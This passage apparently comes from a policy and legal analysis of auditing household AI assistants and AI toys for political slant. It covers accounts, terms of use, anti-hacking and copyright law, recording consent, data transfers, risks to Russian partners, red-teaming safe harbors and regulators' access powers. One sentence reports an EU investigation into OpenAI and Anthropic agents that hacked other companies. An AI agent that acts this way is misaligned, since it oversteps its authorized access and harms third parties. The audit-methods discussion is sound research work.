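An auditor may find it easiest to buy an Alice speaker outside Russia. Yandex (2022) announced that shops in Uzbekistan had begun selling its speakers, each with a subscription to its Yandex Plus service. Paying for one in Russia is harder because foreign cards stopped working there after Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian business in March 2022. But a speaker from Uzbekistan has different country markers, so the auditor can't assume that it answers like one from Russia.

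A Russian account takes more work. Yandex's *Registration by phone number* describes a simplified account that needs only a code sent by text message, but each phone number can have only one. An auditor who wants every marker to be Russian therefore needs a Russian SIM card for each one. *SIM cards*, a guide for foreigners from the Moscow university HSE, lists the requirements for getting a SIM card since January 2025. They include a notarized translation of the passport, a Russian insurance number, a confirmed account on the state services website and a visit to a bank, where the applicant looks into a camera and repeats a sequence of numbers in Russian.

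The guide also gives a limit of ten active SIM cards per person. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues gave each test persona ten accounts. An auditor in Russia who did the same using simplified registration would use up one person's whole allowance on a single persona.

Yandex's *Account registration* recommends registering under a real name, which Yandex may check against a passport if the owner loses access. An auditor who invents a name for a persona and then forgets the password could therefore lose the account and weeks of planned history.

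Sanctions can block both goods and payments. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) exclude anyone under US sanctions and require all users to obey US export rules. Those rules cover most electrical goods going to Russia, so a team may need a license to ship an American Echo to Moscow. The United States also put Sberbank, the maker of GigaChat, under blocking sanctions in 2022. An American university has to check the current sanctions list before it pays even a few dollars for access to GigaChat.

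### Asking a thousand questions

Providers' terms of use were mostly written with customers, scrapers and fraudsters in mind, and an auditor can look like any of them. The main clauses are these:

| | Amazon | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated use | No robots or data-gathering tools; software agents must identify themselves | No automated access that violates a web page's machine-readable instructions | May refuse queries from programs that break its terms |
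| False identity | No intentional deception | No fake accounts | No impersonating others or misleading Yandex |
| What a breach can cost | Access to Alexa, without notice or refund, and possibly the whole account | Access to Google's services | Refused queries |

Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) allow only "personal and non-commercial use", and its British terms have the same limit. A professor's study isn't commercial, but it is hard to call personal. A commercial tester such as NewsGuard would find both conditions harder to meet.

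An auditor who follows Amazon's rules for agents reveals to Amazon which questions come from a test, and Amazon could then answer those questions differently. Amazon defines an agent as any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for someone. Agents must identify themselves in every web request, must not imitate the speed of human typing, and must answer truthfully if asked whether they are a computer. The bots in the election audit by Damião and colleagues typed at a human pace, so they would have broken these rules on alexa.com.

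It is less clear whether a computer that reads questions aloud to an Echo counts as an agent. It seems to fit the definition, but it sends no web requests of its own, and Amazon evidently wrote the technical requirements with browsers in mind.

Google's rule on automation is narrower. It covers automated access that ignores instructions such as the files that list pages web crawlers should avoid, and a spoken question doesn't involve any such instructions. But Google also prohibits "adversarial prompting" outside its own safety and bug testing programs, according to a copy of its terms kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Asking for reasons to vote for each of two candidates hardly seems adversarial. NewsGuard's requests for fake news bulletins probably were, as were some of the hour-long conversations in which PIRG tried to get toys to misbehave.

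Yandex's search license, dated December 2025, also limits the service to personal, non-commercial use and makes users solely responsible for the legality of the questions they ask the search engine's AI mode (Yandex). The ban on misleading the company comes from its user agreement for Turkey. Alice may have further terms, but these show what Yandex expects of its users.

None of these clauses forbids taking a speaker abroad. Amazon reserves the right to restrict Alexa outside the United States, and Yandex to restrict its services by location and language. An auditor using a German account on a Canadian connection is therefore more likely to be blocked than to breach the terms. Giving a false street address is riskier, because Amazon (2026) bans intentional deception in its acceptable use policy. The auditor can avoid this problem by using a local partner's real address, with permission. It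 also makes sense to leave Alexa's calling service off, because Amazon's *Alexa Communication Usage Guidelines* for Britain forbid false phone numbers and automated account creation.

For most auditors, losing accounts is the main risk. The half-fraction design with one extra device needs 17 combinations of country markers, or 34 accounts with two for each combination. If all 34 share a payment card, Amazon could easily connect them and close them halfway through the audit. The account holder also accepts the terms on behalf of everyone who uses the account, so if an auditor tests on a family's account, the whole family could lose access.

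Amazon could also sue, and its American terms send disputes to courts in King County, Washington. But a company suing for breach of contract normally has to prove a loss to recover much money, and a few thousand spoken questions cost Amazon very little.

### Can breaking the terms be a crime?

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Researchers worried for years that violating a website's terms would break this law. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, challenged the law because they wanted to create fictitious employers and job seekers to test hiring websites for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that violating a consumer website's terms does not by itself break the law. The decision came from a trial court, so other judges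 don't have to follow it.

The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide a year later. *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) concerned a police officer who took money to search a license plate database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted parts for a bad reason. It left open whether a contract alone can put something off limits or a technical barrier, such as a password, is needed.

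An auditor who asks a speaker ordinary questions from a valid account is therefore fairly safe from prosecution. Someone who keeps opening new accounts after Amazon has blocked the old ones is more at risk. In November 2025 Amazon used the same law in a civil suit against the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent had entered customers' Amazon accounts with their permission.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people under this law for good-faith security research. But the policy covers research into security flaws, and an assistant's habit of praising only one candidate isn't clearly a security flaw.

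Copyright law is a smaller obstacle than it appears. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking the digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for one covering tests of AI systems' trustworthiness, including tests for biased answers. The Office refused, but one of its officials, Suzy Wilson, said the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

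Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* adds that she thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Office, disagreed. For household assistants, Perlmutter's reasoning seems right. Talking to a speaker does not bypass any technical protection, and a copyright exemption would not restore an account that a company had closed.

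In the same round, the U.S. Copyright Office renewed an exemption for "jailbreaking" voice assistant devices, which lets owners bypass locks to run or remove software. This can help an auditor get into the speaker, but not the language model, which is on the provider's servers. The exemption also doesn't cancel Amazon's contractual ban on reverse engineering.

The jailbreaking exemption will probably last until October 2030. In October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Petitions for new exemptions were due in August 2026, so researchers who missed that date must wait for the next round.

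### Who else is in the recording?

When a smart speaker is tested in a family's kitchen, the auditor's microphone may record children, visitors and a neighbor on the phone. An auditor can avoid recording anyone by using a synthetic voice in an empty room.

US federal law allows a recording if one participant in the conversation consents. About a dozen states, including California and Washington, generally require everyone's consent for private conversations. Suppose an auditor leaves a recorder running next to an Echo in Los Angeles and captures two guests talking in confidence. Under California law, a first offense can bring a fine of up to $2,500 or a year in jail, and the guests can sue for $5,000 per violation. In Germany, recording someone's private speech without authority can bring up to three years in prison. In both places, the auditor needs consent from the guests as well as the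 host.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties whenever a recorded person is identifiable. It exempts purely personal or household activities, which may cover a family that records itself for fun but not a university that collects the recordings. The law also gives special protection to political opinions. If a recording includes a guest saying "I'd never vote for him," the university needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as a research exemption with safeguards, to keep that sentence. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though a small study that made an honest mistake would be very unlikely to face a fine near that size.

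Auditors can avoid most of this trouble by recording through a cable. Some speakers have an audio output, and a recorder plugged into it captures the assistant's answer but no other sounds in the room. On other devices, the recorder can start with the question and stop at the end of the reply. Real households would still need to tell visitors about the test, and researchers would need a way to delete anything recorded by accident.

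### Sending the records home

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the European Union. Data can go freely to countries whose protection the European Commission has judged adequate, but some of these decisions leave out most universities. The decision for Canada covers only organizations subject to the country's federal law on commercial data, which generally doesn't apply to universities. The decision for the United States, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, covers only organizations that join a certification scheme, and most universities can't join. A team in Berlin that wants to share family recordings with colleagues at a university in Toronto will therefore usually need to sign a contract containing the Commission's standard clauses and assess the risks of the transfer.

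Russia requires organizations that collect its citizens' personal data to store it first in databases inside the country, and to notify Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, before sending it abroad. For a political audit, the notification may be worse than the storage rule because it reveals the audit to the state.

China's 2024 data export rules waive the main formalities for ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year. The waiver doesn't cover sensitive data, which includes any personal data about a child under 14. Exporting a recording of one identifiable child talking to a plush toy could therefore require a standard contract filed with the authorities, or an official certification. Using a synthetic voice to ask the toy the same questions would create no personal data about a child.

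Foreign researchers also can't survey Chinese families on their own. Rules dating from 2004 require them to work through a licensed Chinese agency, and social surveys need approval in advance. Playing questions to a toy in a laboratory would hardly count as a social survey, but recruiting 50 households and asking about their politics, as the Princeton team did with ChatGPT users, very likely would.

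The simplest solution is often to keep the audio in the country where it was recorded. A local partner can transcribe the assistant's answers, remove everyone else's words and send only the text. The team abroad then can't check the transcription or hear a change in volume like Miiloo's, so some mistakes will go unnoticed.

### Publishing the answers

Since March 2022, it has been a crime in Russia to publicly spread "knowingly false information" about the country's armed forces. The basic offense now carries up to five years in prison, and the maximum rises to 15 if a court finds grave consequences. In December 2022, a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years for a broadcast about the killings in Bucha. One of Policy Genome's seven test questions was about those killings. A Russian researcher who published an answer key marking Alice wrong for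 denying Russian responsibility would be making a claim very similar to Yashin's.

Asking is less dangerous than publishing, but it isn't entirely safe. Since September 2025, Russians have faced fines of 3,000 to 5,000 rubles for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist works. It is unclear whether asking Alice a question could count as such a search.

Working with foreigners is also legally risky in Russia. Under a 2022 law, the authorities can declare anyone under foreign influence a "foreign agent", even if that person received no foreign money. Foreign agents must label what they publish and report on their finances, and they may not teach in state schools or universities. Russia also keeps a list of "undesirable" foreign organizations, which has included the Atlantic Council, the think tank that runs DFRLab, since 2019 and Yale University since July 2025.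 A Russian who helped DFRLab repeat its comparison of Yandex searches could be fined the first time and imprisoned for up to four years for doing it again.

In China, an auditor has more reason to worry about where the material comes from. The counter-espionage law, which the government broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", a vague phrase that could cover a lot. A person who buys a toy in a shop and writes down its answers is probably in little danger, but an employee who passed a toy maker's internal test records to a foreign newsletter would run a much greater risk.

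### The partner carries most of the risk

If a team in Toronto designs and publishes an audit of Alice while a colleague in Kazan hosts the speaker, the Canadians might lose their accounts and could no longer travel safely to Russia. A Russian court might also convict them in their absence. The colleague in Kazan, whose family lives in the same city, can be searched, dismissed or arrested.

This colleague would also be easy to identify. Russian phone numbers are tied to identity documents, Yandex accounts to phone numbers, and questions to accounts. *FSB Seeks 24/7 Access to Yandex Smart Home System* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that the Federal Security Service (FSB) demanded round-the-clock access to Alice and Yandex's smart home system, and that a Moscow court fined Yandex 10,000 rubles in June 2025 for refusing. The refusal is mildly reassuring about the past, but the fine was trivial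 and the FSB clearly wanted access.

Yandex does hand over other data to the Russian authorities. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, citing the company's transparency report, counted 42,300 such cases in the first half of 2025, up 44% (UNN's *"Yandex" leaks user information to the Russian authorities*). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to publicize the figure, and attention to the requests has centered on transport and delivery data. There is no public evidence that a question to Alice has led to an arrest, but a partner still has to decide whether to take part without knowing who can read the logs.

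Leaving the partner's name out of the paper doesn't hide it from Yandex. The audit would also stand out, because few households ask about Bucha five times in one evening, in exactly the same synthetic voice, with a minute between questions.

To protect the colleague in Kazan, the team could have them test only harmless questions, such as the height of a mountain or the plot of a Pushkin story, and ask an Alice speaker outside Russia both these and the dangerous ones. If the two speakers answer the harmless questions differently, location matters. If their answers match, the team has learned less, because Yandex might apply special rules in Russia only to sensitive subjects. This is a serious loss for a study of how country affects political answers, but it is better than risking the colleague's imprisonment.

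University ethics boards may overlook the risk to a colleague who hosts a smart speaker, since they mainly exist to protect the people being studied and the colleague isn't one of them. The team should therefore agree in advance that the colleague can stop the audit or veto publication without being asked why.

### Would a safe harbor help?

Many researchers want AI companies to promise not to punish honest testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two such commitments, and more than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed accepted rules for disclosing what they found. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. The technical safe harbor would be more useful for a household audit, because a company is much more likely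 to close a researcher's account than to sue.

Some companies already offer narrower protection. Google, for example, makes an exception for its own testing programs, but its AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and problems with the content of answers, so it presumably wouldn't cover a political double standard. In January 2026 the security company HackerOne published a standard promise that firms can adopt to authorize good-faith AI research on their systems, but it protects researchers only from the firms that adopt it.

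Protections for researchers could be abused. A propagandist who wanted Alexa+ to narrate a false story could claim to be testing it, and Amazon couldn't easily tell from the log whether that was true. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on the researcher's conduct, and that companies could let independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies. Leaving that decision to independent bodies would also stop a company from giving access only to friendly researchers. Some impostors would still get through, but they can already open ordinary accounts.

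Vetting is a problem for the auditor too, because if Amazon knew which accounts belonged to researchers, it could treat them better than its customers. Software agents that must identify themselves raise the same problem. A university could instead hold a sealed list of the accounts and questions, and open it only if Amazon suspended an account. The accounts might be unusable for a few days, but the audit could then resume.

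Companies can also object that outside tests endanger customers' privacy. This objection is strong against unsupervised access to donated recordings but weak against test personas, which involve no real household. A safe harbor could cover tests with personas immediately and require consent and secure storage for all other tests.

Even a generous promise from one company would not fully cover a device built by several. A researcher testing HomeView might need promises from both Apple and Google. If Yandex promised never to close an auditor's account or sue over the results, the colleague in Kazan would be no safer from prosecution, because the promise wouldn't bind a Russian prosecutor.

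## Who has the legal power to demand access or records?

A safe harbor would protect auditors only while they question a device from the outside. But some public authorities, and in a few cases researchers and ordinary users, can compel a company to hand over records or let them test its systems. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these powers to address issues other than political answers, such as dangerous AI models, choking hazards or personal data, so each power covers only part of a household assistant.

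### Testing the underlying model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, against developers of general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. It can demand documents and test a model through its programming interface or source code, either itself or through experts it appoints. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

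A university can't use these powers. Its best route is to persuade the Act's scientific panel of independent experts to formally alert the Commission to a risky model. A toy maker that builds on another company's model is in a stronger position because it can file a complaint against the developer.

The Act covers political content only in extreme cases. Its strictest duties concern the "systemic risks" of the most powerful models, and its preamble lists harm to democratic processes as one of these risks. A model that pushed millions of voters toward one party might pose such a risk, but slightly warmer descriptions of one party than another probably would not.

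The first cases are unrelated to politics. In October, the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, though some lawyers disputed that the Act covered such incidents (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has not announced a test of any model prompted by the model's answers through a smart speaker.

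Testing only the model would also miss some of the most important faults. In 2024, Alexa treated Trump and Harris differently, apparently because of Amazon's list of blocked names. An official who had questioned only Alexa's language model might well have found that it treated the two alike.

The AI Office can supervise a finished product when one company develops both the product and the model, as Google does with its Home Speaker. For Apple's HomeView, which relies on Google's model, national authorities do most of the supervising. But the Act places few requirements on an ordinary assistant. Mainly, it must make clear that it is an AI and must not manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm.

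### American auditors, committees and commissions

In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*); Amazon and Apple are not among them. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", so missing the deadline breaks no law.

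Google's auditor could examine Gemini, the model behind Google's own speaker and Siri AI, but not the instructions that Apple adds. Anthropic's auditor could examine a little of Alexa+, because Amazon has said that Alexa+ uses Claude alongside Amazon's own models. Neither auditor would see Amazon's news sources or its list of blocked names. The auditors will assess safety rather than political balance, and each will work for the company it examines. Outside researchers will see the findings only if the companies publish them.

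So far, American politicians have learned more about an assistant's political answers than any auditor has, because Amazon briefed House staff in 2024. A congressional committee can also subpoena records, including those about political content, but committees pursue what their majority cares about. A Republican chairman asked about an answer that helped a Democrat, and it is less certain that he would have asked about one that helped a Republican.

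The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer detailed questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. It has used this power to study AI companion products. Senators supported that investigation in a March 2026 letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) and urged the agency to use its full authority against toy sellers who deceive parents. The FTC polices deceptive and unfair business practices, so a slanted answer alone would give it little basis for a case. A company that advertised its assistant as politically neutral while knowing it was not would be easier to pursue. Any attempt to punish the slant itself would face First Amendment objections.

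### Researcher access to a service

In the European Union, researchers can demand data themselves, but only from very large services. The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can request internal data from these services to study systemic risks, which expressly include effects on elections and civic discourse. They apply through a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organization, are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. A separate right, which nonprofits can also use, covers data already publicly accessible on the service.

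Such access could let a researcher learn how many people asked for reasons to vote for each candidate and how often a filter blocked the reply, which talking to a speaker cannot reveal. The only figures of this kind for Alexa came from the anonymous source who described Amazon's 2024 briefing.

But none of the 28 services designated by the end of August 2026 is a voice assistant. The three search engines among them are Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Amazon is on the list for its store, not for Alexa.

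The Commission's decision on ChatGPT could still extend the DSA's rules for very large search engines to household assistants. The Commission accepted that a chatbot can be a search engine, and the DSA's definition of a search engine includes answering a "voice request". Alexa+ and Gemini for Home both search the web, so either could qualify if enough Europeans use it. Amazon's figure of hundreds of millions of customers doesn't show how many live in the EU.

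It is also unclear how much of a chatbot the designation covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it doesn't search the web for every answer. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the part of the chatbot that answers without searching could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, researchers might get records of how a smart speaker answered "who won the election?", which needs a search, but not of how it answered "who should I vote for?", which may not.

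The closest existing use of these powers is by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems. It is using researcher access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, take readers away from news sites. A similar request could cover the search results that a smart speaker reads out, as long as they come from a designated search engine, but not what the speaker's provider does with them.

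The process is slow. OpenAI declared its user numbers in October 2025, and the Commission aimed to decide by the end of March 2026 (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026)). It decided on 31 August and gave OpenAI four months to comply. On the same schedule, a provider that declared its numbers today would have no obligations to researchers until early 2028.

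Getting approval can be difficult too. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator had received eight applications for researcher access by the end of 2025, and that applicants had withdrawn six of them. The detailed rules had applied for only about two months by then, so the withdrawals may reflect the newness of the procedure more than its long-term prospects.

### Media law for voices

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among its states that took effect in 2020, applies more directly to political content because its purpose is to protect diversity of opinion. It covers services that select and present other people's journalism to more than a million users a month in Germany. These services must explain their main selection criteria, must not discriminate against particular news outlets without good reason, and must give documents to a state media authority on request.

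A smart speaker that reads out the news could fall under these rules. An authority could then ask Amazon why Alexa uses one news agency more than another. But the treaty protects news outlets, not candidates, so the authority may have no basis for a demand if the language model praises one party without drawing on any journalism.

The providers could also challenge the demand itself. In a 2023 case about an Austrian law, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state generally can't impose such blanket duties on online services based in another member state. Amazon runs its European business from Luxembourg and Google from Ireland. No German authority is known to have used the treaty to get records of an assistant's political answers.

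Britain's Media Act 2024 sets rules for radio on voice assistants, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, supervises. If someone asks a designated assistant for a British station, it has to play that station, and its provider may not charge the broadcaster or insert its own advertisements. The rules would stop an assistant from playing a rival when a listener asks for a political talk station, but they give Ofcom no say over how the assistant answers a question about the prime minister.

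### The device as a product

In November 2026 the British government was investigating a plush bunny with an AI chatbot, sold on Amazon and eBay for children aged three and up. An adult from the campaign group Alliance 4 Children had talked to it while posing as a young child and received sexual answers. Campaigners found at least 28 AI toys, including the bunny, on sale in Britain without evidence of safety testing, according to Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*.

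Amazon removed the bunny, but it reappeared under a different seller about 48 hours later, and Amazon removed it again (Bot Mutiny, *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys*, 2026, summarizing the *Guardian*). On 20 November, campaigners delivered a letter from 52 members of Parliament asking the Business Secretary to use existing powers to stop sales of AI toys to children until the toys are proven safe (Mortimer, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, 2026).

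British authorities can buy products to test them, demand documents, and order a dangerous product off the market. These orders are hard to enforce against a foreign maker with no office, staff or bank account in Britain, because a court in the maker's own country is unlikely to enforce a British safety notice.

Product law therefore passes responsibility along the supply chain. Under the UK government's *The UK's new product safety framework* (2026), if the manufacturer isn't in the UK, its authorized representative there counts as the producer, and if it has no representative, the importer does. Officials can hold an importer responsible because it has an address, a warehouse and money to lose. But when a parent in Leeds buys a toy directly from a seller in Shenzhen through a website, there may be no commercial importer, and the marketplace may be the only company involved that a British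 official can visit.

In March 2026 the government proposed more duties for marketplaces, which would have to take care to keep dangerous products off their sites, check sellers' contact details and answer authorities' requests for information. For some high-risk products, the proposal would also require a responsible company based in Britain. The consultation closed in June. In an experiment cited in the proposal, the consumer group Which? got a dangerous heater listed on four marketplaces two months after they had removed an identical one. The bunny was listed again after only two days.

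The EU has already used the DSA to penalize an online marketplace. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a Chinese-founded marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, about two years after designating it under the act. Regulators can sometimes act against foreign manufacturers too. In September 2025 the Chinese robot toy company Apitor settled US charges that its app had let another company collect children's location data, though the authorities suspended the $500,000 penalty because Apitor couldn't pay.

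All of this helps little with politics, because Britain's current definition of a safe product concerns people's health and safety. A typical official notice, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *2026-08-14 Safety Report* (2026), warns that the hands and feet of a Chinese-made robot can break off and choke a child. The definition could also cover a toy that repeats a request to jump off a balcony, as one did in a campaigner's test, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a toy that gives Beijing's position on Taiwan.

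A safety investigation could still reveal information a political auditor needs, such as the name of the underlying model. British officials could rarely share it, because the Enterprise Act 2002 generally forbids them to disclose what they learn about a company through such investigations. Printing the model's name on the box would be simpler. Spichak reports in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* that Emily Goodacre, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, wants toys to carry labels about their model, training data and guardrails. Spichak also reports that the toy Miiloo runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Knowing this, an auditor can compare the two.

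New toy laws mostly broaden the definition of safety rather than expand access to records. The EU's Toy Safety Regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 and applies fully from 1 August 2030, including in Northern Ireland (Business Wales' *Toys safety regulations* (2026)). It requires manufacturers to consider children's mental health and to provide a digital "product passport" with information about each toy's compliance. The rest of the UK is still deciding, and its call for evidence on AI toys and other subjects closed in October.

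In the United States, California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires safeguards for children and users at risk of suicide. It exempts speakers that work only as voice assistants and don't build a relationship with the user. A talking toy bear would more likely be covered, but the law sets no requirements for its political behavior. Another California bill, introduced the same month, proposed a four-year ban on toys with companion chatbots, which would keep them out of shops but wouldn't give researchers any records.

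Marketplaces can also make demands. eBay has announced a worldwide ban on AI toys (Brinsa, in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*). Giella reports that Amazon now approves AI toy brands in advance, although the campaign group Fairplay complains that it isn't clear how. Amazon can therefore require documents from a maker in Shenzhen that wants to sell on its site but would ignore a letter from London, though Amazon has no duty to share those documents with anyone.

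### What a household can request

Users have the broadest right to records and need no one's approval. Under the GDPR, people in the EU can ask a provider for a copy of their personal data, including political content, and the provider normally has to respond within a month. The copy should include recordings, transcripts and whatever the company has inferred about the user, such as an interest in religion or a political party. People in Britain, California, Russia and China have similar rights, though a user in Russia who asked Yandex for political records would draw attention to those records.

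An auditor can use these records to check what the speaker heard and whether it had stored a test persona's history, but usually not to learn why it gave a particular answer. The provider's hidden instructions, filters and blocked names aren't personal data, so a family can learn that the speaker heard a candidate's name correctly but not why it refused to discuss him. The GDPR entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan.

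People have requested records from providers of household assistants many times, with uneven results. Amazon's replies in the Echo study were incomplete. In 2018, the German magazine *c't* reported that a customer who had never used Alexa asked Amazon for his data and received about 1,700 recordings of a stranger. Auditors should check that a file belongs to the right household before analyzing it.

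Research requests may also become easier to refuse. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies reject requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A provider could argue that a political audit falls into this category.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is of limited use for auditing assistants' political behavior. It gives users a right to the data from their connected devices and lets them have it sent directly to someone else, such as a university. It mentions virtual assistants by name, but covers them only where they interact with a connected product or a related service. The record of a user telling Alexa to turn on a lamp is covered, but the record of a user asking who should win the election probably isn't. A lawyer could argue that the speaker is itself a connected product, but the Act mostly excludes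 recorded content and information that a company has inferred.

Regulators can demand more than users can. In 2019 Hamburg's data protection authority opened proceedings over Google having people listen to Assistant recordings, and Google paused the practice across the EU. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long. These are the clearest cases of authorities acting on a household assistant's records, and both were about privacy.

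### One speaker, three countries

Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes a speaker, runs it on an American developer's model and sells it through Amazon to a family in Hamburg. A week before an election, the speaker gives reasons to vote for one candidate but refuses to give any for her rival.

| Who asks | What they can get | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The developer's documents and access to the model | The maker's instructions and filters |
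| German product-safety authority | Technical papers and the software inside the speaker | Most of what happens on the maker's servers |
| State media authority | Criteria for selecting news, if the speaker has over a million German users | Anything, if it has fewer |
| Data protection authority | Records of how the maker handles personal data | Political rules that involve no personal data |
| The family | Its own recordings, transcripts and inferred interests | The reason for the refusal |
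| Approved researchers | Data from Google Search, Bing or ChatGPT, if the speaker uses one of them | Data held by the maker |
| The developer's auditor in the United States | The developer's internal safety controls | The speaker |

The most likely cause is a list of blocked names, like Amazon's in 2024, which would be on the maker's servers. No one in the table has a clear right to see it. The 2023 court ruling wouldn't protect a Chinese company with no base in the EU, so the media authority might have a better legal claim against such a company than against Amazon, though it would have a harder time enforcing that claim. Chinese officials could easily visit the maker's offices, but they have no obvious reason to help with a German election.

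The family and a researcher could learn more by working together. The family's transcript would show whether the speaker had heard both names correctly, and the researcher could ask the American model the same two questions directly. If the model treated both candidates alike, they would have reason to suspect the maker. Amazon could then ask the maker for an explanation as a condition of keeping the speaker on sale. But the maker may not want to show its filters to Amazon, which sells competing speakers.

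## What do these cases suggest for the oversight of ambient agents?

The family in Hamburg at least knew what it had asked, so it could ask again. With an ambient agent, there may be no question to repeat, because this kind of assistant runs in the background across devices, remembers, starts conversations and carries out tasks. No household product does all of this well yet, but products on sale already do parts of it.

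### What the products do now

Amazon markets Alexa+ in Germany as *Ambient KI* (ambient AI), which *Alexa+ jetzt auch in Deutschland* describes as an assistant that works across devices rather than in a single app. Memory is the most developed part of this design. Hüber reports in *Alexa+ im Browser* that conversations started on an Echo speaker appear under "recent chats" on alexa.com, where users can continue them with the same preferences.

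Alexa+ also carries out tasks. At its Japanese launch, a presenter had it put a raincoat in her shopping cart and book a table for four (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). It asked her to confirm before it made the booking. Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, said Alexa could eventually "just order ahead of time" for families who buy groceries often enough (Gerut, 2025, *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*).

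Speaking first is the least developed ability of ambient agents, and it mostly happens under rules the user has set. Amazon's *How Do Alexa Occupancy Routines Work?* explains how to make an Echo start a news briefing when someone enters the room. A doorbell feature from Ring, which Amazon owns, "proactively interacts" with delivery people. ElliQ, a talking device for older adults, prompts its owner several times a day with jokes or questions. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI is planning a home speaker that would become more proactive as it learned from sources such as the user's email, though it had no release date in July.

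Amazon also sells wearables called Bee, which can turn products mentioned in everyday conversation into shopping suggestions. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, notes that users have to opt in. By contrast, Amazon switched some Prime members to Alexa+ by default, and they complained of unsolicited responses and a sense of being monitored, according to EMARKETER's *Alexa+ rolls out by default and tests user trust*.

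No assistant in these examples brings up politics on its own, so much of what follows is preparation for a problem that nobody has yet measured.

### Auditing a remark that nobody asked for

Suppose a woman in Toronto walks into her kitchen and her speaker reads out five news stories. The speaker's political behavior is in its choice of stories and sources, including what it leaves out. Amazon's *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?* says that its personalized briefings, which users currently have to request, draw on articles licensed from local, national and global news partners. It doesn't say how Alexa+ chooses among them. In Canada, Amazon has connected Alexa+ to the CBC, the public broadcaster, which the Conservative leader campaigned on defunding in 2025. Relying on the CBC may be sensible, but some Canadians would see it as taking a side.

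Google lets users choose the sources for their briefings, as Sood (2026) describes in *Gemini for Home update brings better weather forecasts, news briefs, and more*. This choice makes slant harder to attribute. If a family picks three conservative newspapers and gets a conservative briefing, Google has done what the family wanted. The auditor therefore has to compare the briefing with what those newspapers published that morning.

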